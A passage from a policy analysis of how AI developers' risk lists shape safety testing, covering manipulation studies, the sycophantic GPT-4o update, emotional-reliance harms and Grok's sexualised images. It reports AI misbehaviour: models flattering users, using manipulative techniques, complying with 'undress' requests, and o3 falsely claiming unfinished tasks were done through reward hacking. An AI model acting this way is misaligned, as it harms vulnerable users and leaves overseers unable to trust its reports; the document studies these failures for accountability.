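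The OpenAI column combines the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, with the September card for GPT-6 Astra and the October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The Anthropic column uses the September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's newer card, for Claude Fable 5.2, also has sections on biological threats, cyberattacks, general harmlessness and malicious influence campaigns, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Google column uses the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October. Google released a newer model in November, announced in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).

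| Harm | Listed in the EU Code? | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Listed | Result | Result | Section |
| Cyberattack | Listed | Result | Result | Section |
| Loss of control | Listed | Section | Result | Section |
| Manipulation | Listed | – | Result | Section |
| Automated AI research | Not separately | Result | Result | Result |
| Mental health | Unlisted | Section | Result | – |
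| Safety of children | Unlisted | Section | Result | – |
| Bias | Unlisted | – | Result | – |
| Election integrity | Unlisted | – | Result | – |
| Tracking and surveillance | Unlisted | – | Result | – |
| False statements | Unlisted | Section | – | – |

More than a year after the Code appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic both test for harms that it does not require them to test for. This rules out the critics' most extreme claim, that a list stops all other testing. A weaker claim, that the companies would have tested for these harms more thoroughly without a list, could still be true.

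In the row on automated AI research, all three companies report results, and all three include this risk in their own policies. This suggests that companies' own lists matter as well as the Code's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model High for AI self-improvement, Critical for cybersecurity, and High for biology and chemistry, the three categories it tracks. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish.

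Tests described by the same word in a table can also differ greatly in depth. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the section on simulated conversations with users in mental distress is less than a page long, and the one on users under 18 is about two pages. The chapters on alignment and monitoring, which relate mostly to loss of control, run to about 50 pages. Length is a crude measure, since a company needs little space to report a test it has described before. OpenAI had already published an *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on mental health and emotional reliance, and the October update lists another test, MentalHealthBench. Still, the gap is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference in effort.

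Anthropic's results show why outsiders benefit from seeing both kinds of test together. In long conversations, the differences between Opus 5.5 and its predecessor followed no clear pattern by list. Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons, a listed risk, but worse on tracking and surveillance, an unlisted harm. It also did worse on influence operations, which overlap with the Code's entry on manipulation, and about the same on child safety and mental health. Someone who saw only the first two results might suspect that Anthropic had improved on a listed risk at the expense of an unlisted harm.

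Some developers organise their reports much more closely around the listed dangers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses malicious use and loss of control, and then the model's capabilities in CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Google's report has a similar structure. The companies may have written these documents to satisfy rules about severe risks, and may report other tests elsewhere. xAI may also never have had much interest in testing for bias, which would be neglect.

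### Competing explanations for the gaps

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people involved in building or evaluating models. Their answers suggest that harms go untested or unreported for at least four reasons that have little to do with risk lists.

Some harms are hard to measure. One interviewee said that bias depends heavily on context and that there are no evaluations for it, and another described how long it takes to design a new framework. The researchers think a lack of reliable methods helps explain why developers report little about privacy and moderators' working conditions. But difficulty is a poor explanation for the decline in environmental reporting, since developers reported those impacts in 2022. It doesn't fully explain the gap on bias either, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both used BBQ, an imperfect bias test.

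Developers also test for some harms before good methods exist. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google called research on severe manipulation "nascent" and its own assessment exploratory. Yet manipulation takes up 15 pages of the Gemini 4 Argon report, compared with 12 for CBRN weapons and 7 for cyberattacks. Manipulation is on both Google's risk list and the EU's. This suggests that how hard a harm is to test for depends partly on priorities, and that a company will work on a poorly understood harm if it has a strong enough reason. A critic could fairly ask what the same effort would have achieved for emotional dependence.

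Concern for reputation can lead companies to focus on a harm or to keep quiet about it. One interviewee said companies concentrate on toxic output because it already features in their assessments of corporate risk, while bias and unequal performance seem less likely to embarrass them. This fits the scores, in which reporting on sensitive content held up better than reporting on bias. Fear of embarrassment seems to discourage companies from publishing information about their environmental impact. Another developer called it a "touchy subject" on which companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. If so, companies may measure more of their energy use than they disclose.

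Commercial value explains much of the rest. One developer at a for-profit company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Customers will notice if a model makes things up, and OpenAI tests for this using cases that users have flagged. Few customers will ask what a data labeller in another country earned. Publishing energy figures may even hurt a developer, since they could help rivals estimate how much computing power it used.

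The remark about regulation is the evidence here that bears most closely on the effect of lists. It supports both the defenders' claim that naming a risk gets it tested and the critics' complaint that leaving out discrimination has a downside. But none of the interviewees quoted in the article's main text describes a compulsory test replacing another one. One person from a non-profit developer mentioned a lack of research staff, but most duties to test for listed risks fall on a few large companies.

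The political explanation depends more than the others on one person's account of one company, which isn't enough to confirm it or rule it out. The same developer who mentioned regulation said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay." That could mean testing for bias less, or testing as before and publishing less. The dates don't fit neatly either, because bias reporting fell in 2024, before President Trump took office, and rose in the third quarter of 2025, when his order against "woke AI" came out. But companies may have anticipated the change in climate, and the rise may come from developers less exposed to American politics.

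These reasons can also combine with a list. A manager who already thinks bias tests are difficult, unprofitable and politically awkward has little reason to defend them when a new rule requires more work on cyberattacks. The list might then trigger a cut to tests that were already vulnerable. Interviewers could look for such cuts by asking developers which evaluations they stopped or postponed when they expanded work on the listed risks, and who had been running them.

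## What happened when manipulation was dropped and added

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion, its name for much the same risk as manipulation, from its tracked categories. The EU Code made assessing harmful manipulation compulsory that July, and Google DeepMind added the risk to its framework in September. In May 2026, OpenAI listed it again in a policy written to satisfy regulators.

These changes are the closest thing to a natural experiment in the history of the lists. If lists drive testing, OpenAI should have tested less for manipulation after dropping it from its list in April 2025 and more after adding it back in May 2026, and Google should have tested more after adding it.

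### OpenAI's persuasion category

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI defined persuasion as convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, but a model could supply it at almost no cost. The company set four levels:

- Low: the model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
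- Medium: it matches typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source, or a conversation with an ordinary person.
- High: it matches a "country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect an election.
- Critical: it can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

The same category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access). Evaluators were to test models in their most dangerous form, using tailored prompts and versions trained for the misuse in question, and to rate them before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its ratings after safeguards were Medium or lower.

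That rule gives a rough idea of the results. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI published findings under the framework for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. It released all six, so it must have rated each one Medium or lower for persuasion after safeguards. For GPT-4.5, released seven weeks before OpenAI dropped the category, OpenAI (2025) reported no significant increase in safety risk over existing models.

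OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion "well before" it did at general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. Under the first framework, a High rating for persuasion would have blocked a release.

### The five criteria

OpenAI revised the framework on 15 April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

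1. Plausible: staff can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. Net new: people could not already cause the harm, at the same scale or cost, with older tools such as those available in 2021.
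5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

A biological attack planned with a model's help could meet all five. A propaganda campaign is harder to classify. It might contribute to a war, but only through a long chain of events with many other causes. Governments also ran such campaigns long before 2021, and their opponents usually have time to respond.

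OpenAI wrote that the framework covers a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not specify which criterion they failed to meet. It also argued that many of these risks need solutions across society, such as technical standards that show where content came from. The company planned to rely on its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its limits on using them for campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

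OpenAI probably removed persuasion more because it thought the risk was not severe, new or sudden enough than because the risk failed the requirement to be measurable. The company's research categories, for risks it does not yet track, include some that nobody can yet measure rigorously. It put nuclear and radiological weapons there, partly because researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. If persuasion had failed only on measurability, it would have belonged there too, but OpenAI left it out.

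Emotional dependence develops gradually, so it would be unlikely to meet the fifth criterion even if there were a perfect test for it. The measurability criterion is also looser than it sounds, because OpenAI only has to be able to build a test, not already have one.

The criterion can still reduce testing. OpenAI measures tracked categories whenever it releases a model covered by the framework, but promises only periodic reviews of the research categories. It would therefore research a severe harm that is hard to measure, but set no capability threshold for it that could delay a release.

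Parts of the old persuasion category survived as research categories. Deception now comes under "undermining safeguards", and social engineering under "long-range autonomy". Both categories concern models that evade oversight or carry out attacks on their own, so neither covers a political campaign that misleads voters using a model that follows instructions.

### The critics' replies

Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (*Fortune*, 2025) that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion and manipulation before release. Oren Etzioni, the founder of a nonprofit that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said that the decision ignored context and that persuasion may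 be especially dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on them. Some members of the European Parliament had a similar concern about the draft EU Code, which they said had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

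An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought the change was reasonable. He said manipulation is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer risk than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

The argument for monitoring is strongest for organised influence operations, because investigators can look for groups of accounts that work together, which a test before release would never reveal. But monitoring starts only after people have been exposed to the model, and it is a poor way to tell whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one. A company could both monitor and test, so the usefulness of monitoring is a weak reason to stop testing.

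### Google's capability level

Google did the opposite five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. Google defines a critical capability level as one at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the manipulation level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result.

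In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google still marked the level as exploratory. It argued against costly security measures for models at this level because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, a harm that is slow and reversible does not qualify for tracking. The two companies may therefore agree about how manipulation does harm but disagree about what belongs on a list.

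Google published the first results under the new level that November, in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The company recruited 610 people online. Some talked with a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Google measured participants' opinions before and after, and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

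Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures but not significantly more persuasive than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative techniques more often than the older model, even in simulated conversations where it wasn't instructed to persuade anyone. Google concluded that the model was not close to the company's alert threshold. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful answers.

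### Nine studies with 10,101 people

Google published the method and much larger results in March 2026. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. They ran separate studies on public policy, finance and health in each country. Every study followed the same steps:

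1. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on a proposed policy.
2. About a third read flashcards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it argued for a side, without revealing that it had instructions to do so. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. For the other half, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.
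3. Participants gave their opinion again and then had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake some of their bonus on that choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and charities, and told participants so at the end.

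They reported the results as odds ratios. Suppose 30 of 100 flashcard readers switch sides, and 45 of 100 chatbot users do. The odds of switching are 30 to 70 for the readers and 45 to 55 for the chatbot users, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot had the same effect as the flashcards.

| Subject | Model compared with flashcards | Effect of telling the model to manipulate |
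|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people strengthened or switched their opinion, and more agreed to sign a petition | No significant difference |
| Finance | More people strengthened or switched their opinion, and more staked their bonus | More people strengthened their opinion |
| Health | More people switched with manipulative instructions; fewer strengthened their opinion without them | More people switched their opinion |

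The model used manipulative techniques more often when instructed to manipulate, but on most measures it was equally persuasive without those instructions. In the policy conversations, at least one such technique appeared in 30.3% of its responses with the instructions and 8.8% without them. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with smaller changes in people's views, and disparaging other groups was correlated with larger ones. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they checked, so some may be due to chance.

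Software can cheaply count manipulative phrases in thousands of simulated conversations, but the count may not predict how many people change their minds. Measuring that took thousands of paid participants and an ethics review. Results also differed significantly between India and the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, which supports Radsch's point about context and makes a thorough test even more expensive.

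One weakness of the studies is that their measures of success count all persuasion, including persuasion by good arguments. People in the finance studies may have changed their minds partly because a conversation helped them understand the funds. Another weakness is that the results depend on how persuasive the flashcards are. In the example above, if the flashcards had persuaded 40 readers instead of 30, the same chatbot would have had an odds ratio of only about 1.2. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in the health studies, where the flashcards contained what looked like reviews from other users and were unusually convincing.

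The studies also didn't cover the use of a model to write propaganda or the manipulation of whole groups, which are central to the EU Code's entry on manipulation. They left out mental health, companionship and romance too, which the researchers suggest for future work. So even a large study of a listed risk produced no direct evidence about emotional dependence. It could still lead to such evidence, because Google released the materials needed to repeat the studies, according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). If researchers adapted them to companion chatbots, that would be spillover from work on manipulation to work on emotional dependence.

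### Did OpenAI's tests stop and return?

OpenAI based its new *Frontier Governance Framework* on legal requirements. It serves as both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and a public summary of the one the EU Code requires. It covers the Code's four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. The older Preparedness Framework also remains in force, but the three categories OpenAI tracked under it in November 2026 did not include persuasion.

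In its new policy, OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It gives no tiers for the fourth risk, manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory" and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. It also argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests before release, nearly the same position it took when it dropped persuasion in 2025.

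This seems to fall short of the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four risks. But the published document is only a summary, and OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail.

| Period | Status of the risk at OpenAI | Stated approach | Related results OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to April 2025 | Tracked category with four levels | Test models before release | Framework findings for six systems, all of which it cleared for release |
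| April 2025 to May 2026 | Not tracked | Usage rules and monitoring; no assessment before release | Tests of emotional reliance |
| After May 2026 | Listed, but without tiers | Exploratory, with a preference for monitoring | Tests of emotional reliance and of deception about the model's own work |

OpenAI still tested for related harms after it dropped the category, including emotional reliance in both its GPT-5 addendum and its GPT-6 Astra card. For Astra, it also checked whether the model lies about its own work, such as by claiming to have finished a coding task when it hasn't. Astra did better than its predecessor on both measures. These tests are useful, but they reveal little about whether a model could change a voter's mind or talk someone into a bad investment.

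The Astra card's opening summary of the most important safety facts does not mention persuasion or manipulation. OpenAI could have reported a test for these later in the card or in a confidential report to the AI Office. It may also have continued some tests privately after April 2025, when it promised to keep studying its models' persuasive abilities.

On the public evidence, OpenAI withdrew its commitment to test for persuasion before release when it dropped the category, and did not restore that commitment when it listed manipulation again. The withdrawal fits the critics' prediction that a company will test a risk less after removing it from its list. The commitment's continued absence suggests that naming a risk is not enough to get it tested, at least within the first few months.

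### What else could explain the pattern

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list is weak evidence that lists influence testing, because companies choose their own lists. If OpenAI's managers had come to think that persuasion tests were not useful, they would have had a reason to drop both the category and the tests, even if the list had no influence on testing. The company's similar reasoning in 2025 and 2026 fits this explanation.

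The EU Code is a better test because the change came from outside the companies. It may have influenced Google, which added manipulation to its framework two months after the Code appeared and published its first results under the new level two months after that. Google could also have started preparing earlier, since drafts of the Code had been public since November 2024.

But Google was already studying manipulation. In 2024, several researchers from the later study helped publish a classification of manipulative techniques, and Akbulut and colleagues took the eight techniques they counted from it. Flynn and colleagues present the new capability level as a continuation of that research and do not mention the Code. Akbulut and colleagues discuss the Code, but mainly to explain why they also measure attempts at manipulation that do no significant harm. Google might therefore have run its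 studies without any EU rule.

Even so, listing manipulation may have changed how Google used the research. Once manipulation had a capability level, evaluators had to judge whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached it, and their judgment became part of the decision to release the model. Without a level, the same study could have appeared as an academic paper months later and had no effect on the release.

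Better methods could also have led to more testing, whatever the lists contained. This may partly explain the testing at Google, where the research developed over several years. It explains less about OpenAI, because Google's published method was available two months before OpenAI called its own approach exploratory. OpenAI may have considered the method too expensive, or a poor guide to influence operations.

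Google and OpenAI both supported the Code, which had newly listed manipulation as a risk, but only Google published detailed studies of it. The companies also differed in their earlier research and their views about testing, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of those differences. Data from more developers would help, especially from one that had no earlier research on manipulation and began testing for it only after signing the Code.

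The case is even weaker as evidence of displacement. Google's reporting on bias had already become vaguer before the company added manipulation in September 2025, so the addition cannot have started that decline. OpenAI published tests of emotional reliance after it removed persuasion from its list, as we would expect if it had moved evaluators from a formerly listed risk to an unlisted harm. But OpenAI was already studying its models' effects on emotional well-being when it removed persuasion, and it had other reasons to expand that work. Staffing records would show whether the people who had tested for persuasion went on to test for emotional reliance.

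## Harms that surfaced outside the lists

Sycophancy, emotional dependence on chatbots and sexualised images of real people have never been among the EU Code's four fixed risks, the dangers on the main American lists or OpenAI's tracked categories. All three caused public scandals in 2025 or early 2026. People had warned of each harm months or years earlier, and accounts from inside the companies give some idea of why testing lagged.

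### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, a pattern researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

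OpenAI's checks before a release were of several kinds:

- automated tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness
- safety tests that could block a release, mostly about malicious users but also about questions on suicide and health
- for models that might be at the frontier, red teaming and tests for severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks
- spot checks, in which experienced staff talked with the model
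- trials with a small number of users

None of these specifically tracked sycophancy. The automated results generally looked good, and the trial users liked the new version. Some staff who talked with it said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

A sycophancy score might have changed that decision, because the staff who had doubts had only their impressions to set against favourable numbers. One of those numbers was how often users returned. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and four of them said that users in the trial were more likely to return daily to this version. As in the multitask model, a well-measured task may have drawn effort from a poorly measured one, but here the well-measured task was keeping users rather than testing for weapons.

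Sycophancy was already a known risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021 and that Anthropic developed a test for it in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had a whole section against sycophancy.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a sycophancy test on which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the faster version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, where lower is better. The card came out in August, a little over three months after the withdrawal and about four years after the 2021 warning. OpenAI had started work on such tests before April, so it needed more than three months, but it was clearly able to develop them.

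A sycophancy test might still have missed the problem. Adler (2025), who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "hadn't run the right tests", but he also wondered what a sycophancy test would have shown.

The closest thing to direct evidence about the role of lists is OpenAI's admission that its process for reviewing general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it tracked. It described its pre-launch testing for known frontier risks as extensive. Listed risks therefore received more careful treatment than sycophancy did. But OpenAI could have built a strong process for listed risks without taking anything from its weaker process for everything else, so the admission doesn't show how much work it would have done on sycophancy without a list.

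OpenAI had also removed persuasion from its list ten days before the update. The removal probably wasn't a cause, because the company's persuasion tests measured whether a model could change people's political opinions, and a model can flatter someone without changing their politics.

The evidence points mainly to neglect. OpenAI had a stated goal and staff who noticed the fault, but it trusted its product metrics more. The list may have contributed by narrowing managers' idea of which dangers should block a release. Confirming that would require records of how managers decided which tests could block a launch.

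### Emotional reliance and self-harm

OpenAI's staff worried about emotional reliance before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's language model, and many Replika users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." No law or company policy listed frontier risks at the time, so a list can't explain why OpenAI didn't turn this early work into a regular test.

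OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* warned in August 2024 that users might form bonds with the model. Early testers had used language that suggested they were doing so, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI called for further study but reported no measurement of the risk. For the four risk categories OpenAI then tracked, the card reports 172 hacking exercises, a trial of how much the model helped novices and experts with questions about biological threats, persuasion studies with more than 3,800 people, and 100 attempts to make the model replicate itself.

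The imbalance between these tests and a written warning is striking, but the card also reports results on some harms outside the four categories. OpenAI used 27 recorded voices to check whether the model performed equally well for people with different accents. It also checked whether the model guessed at traits such as a speaker's race or intelligence. Those tests required a fixed set of recordings, while a test of emotional reliance would have had to follow people over time.

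OpenAI ran such a study that autumn with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. They published the findings in March 2025, seven months after the public warning and while OpenAI's list was in force.

The study had little effect on the product at first. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. OpenAI confirmed in its account of the sycophancy episode that its research on emotional reliance was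 not yet part of its release checks in May 2025.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life in April 2025 after discussing suicide with the chatbot. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

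In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. It also estimated how many users showed signs of each problem. The table gives those estimates, the number of people each would imply among 800 million weekly users, and how often GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in deliberately difficult conversations.

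| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Implied number of people | Score in August 2025 | Score in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |

The August model did best on suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI said it had long tested for, and much worse on the two problems that were new to the standard tests. We would expect this if developers fix what they measure, although the three sets of conversations may differ in difficulty. The improvement looks smaller when people do the grading. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than with the older GPT-4o, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

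Such harms are hard to measure. Suppose 100 of a million conversations show signs of psychosis, and software classifies 99% of conversations correctly. It will find 99 of the 100 but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged conversations will be real cases. The GPT-5 card gave rarity as one reason emotional dependency was hard to test for. Yet OpenAI published a test 81 days after that card, so difficulty cannot account for most of the delay since 2020.

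The lawsuits can't have started this work either. In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems described plans to protect vulnerable users, and OpenAI promised further tests in the GPT-5 card, which came out before the Raine family sued. The lawsuits may have sped up the tests. OpenAI repeated the new tests for GPT-5.1 in November, so they were not just a one-time response to bad publicity.

Self-harm is a different case because OpenAI was already testing for it. After the Raine lawsuit, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and by October it had built a set of long, difficult conversations to check for this. Its earlier tests had covered self-harm but left this weakness in place. The harm was therefore neither displaced from testing nor left unmeasured, and adding it to a list would not by itself have produced a better test.

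The evidence on emotional reliance points more to neglect than to a list drawing effort away. The one hint of a list's influence is that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. Legal duties clearly affected what they looked for, but the company apparently chose the other two subjects itself, and there is no sign that investigators gave up work on distress to make room for them. The pressures that employees described were commercial. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

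### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report that a person working on Grok's image generator had often seen requests to "undress" people since the spring of 2025 and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities.

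In December, xAI added its image editing tools to X, where anyone with an account could use them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok, and that it would refuse to produce anything illegal.

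The early published measurements came from outside groups. AI Forensics, a European research group, studied images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, according to Computer Weekly. On 22 January, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" after tests on its app, its website and X.

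Regulators responded within weeks. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own later that month. By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law, and Reuters had found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The EU agreed in May to ban AI "nudification" tools. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, with a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

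The EU Code mentions such images only among its examples of further risks, so a developer may decide that they are not systemic. In March 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology published the joint letter against the third draft. The letter quoted an international scientific report that counted these images among the "well established" harms of general-purpose AI.

The Code's short list probably didn't draw xAI's attention away from other harms, because the company had hardly anyone working on the listed risks. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, xAI's safety team, whose job included stopping users from building cyberweapons, had two or three people for most of 2025. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

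The same Code did not require OpenAI to test for sexual content either, but OpenAI did. In its October 2025 update, it reported that GPT-5's score for handling requests for sexual content involving minors rose from 0.906 to 0.959. Those tests cover conversations, not image editing, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, two companies facing the same list behaved very differently, and their own priorities explain this better than the list does. Musk was pressing xAI staff to increase "user active seconds", a measure of how long people talked with Grok. Managers there had heard repeated warnings, so this was neglect at the least.

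The case also casts doubt on whether naming the harm in a rule would have been enough. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks from their services, including the spread of illegal content. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. In one report, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. Ofcom is similarly investigating whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026).

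If the EU Code had listed a fifth compulsory risk, the model's developer would have had to assess it, which would have left less room to argue that Grok was outside the assessment. But a company that left its chatbot out of three reports might also have assessed that risk in little detail.

X's existing filters typically found child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, so a picture that Grok had just edited would not automatically be caught. Even a company that took the harm seriously would have needed a new method to detect such images.

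### Tests that no rule required

Developers have also tested for things that no rule named, seemingly for different reasons. Faults in an earlier model prompted some of the tests in the GPT-5 card. OpenAI had noticed that its o3 model sometimes claimed to have finished tasks that it hadn't. Training can encourage this through reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work. OpenAI therefore gave its models tasks they could not complete and checked whether they admitted it. When evaluators asked about images they had removed, o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the more deliberate version of GPT-5. In coding tasks, the rate fell from 47% to 17%.

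These tests are an imperfect counterexample. A model that fools its graders might also fool the people trying to control it, so the work is relevant to a listed risk. Programmers also will not keep paying for a model that lies about finishing the code, so OpenAI had good commercial reasons to test for the problem whatever the lists contained.

The chatbot's new voice mode raised new questions for OpenAI's staff. It led to the accent tests for GPT-4o, which also fitted the company's 2023 promise to the White House to test for bias. It also led to the MIT study, after outside testers began telling the chatbot "I'll miss you".

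Anthropic has kept measuring sycophancy, which its list of catastrophic risks does not cover. In figures that the blogger Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, the company found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The overall average alone would have hidden the higher rates on these two subjects, where people may be most vulnerable.

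The clearest case of testing without outside pressure is Anthropic's work on model welfare, the question of whether an AI system could have interests that matter morally. Anthropic announced a research programme on the question in April 2025. The next month it included a welfare assessment in its system card for Claude Opus 4, two months before the EU Code mentioned non-human welfare among its examples. The assessment came from staff who thought the question important. No regulator required it, and few customers were asking for it.

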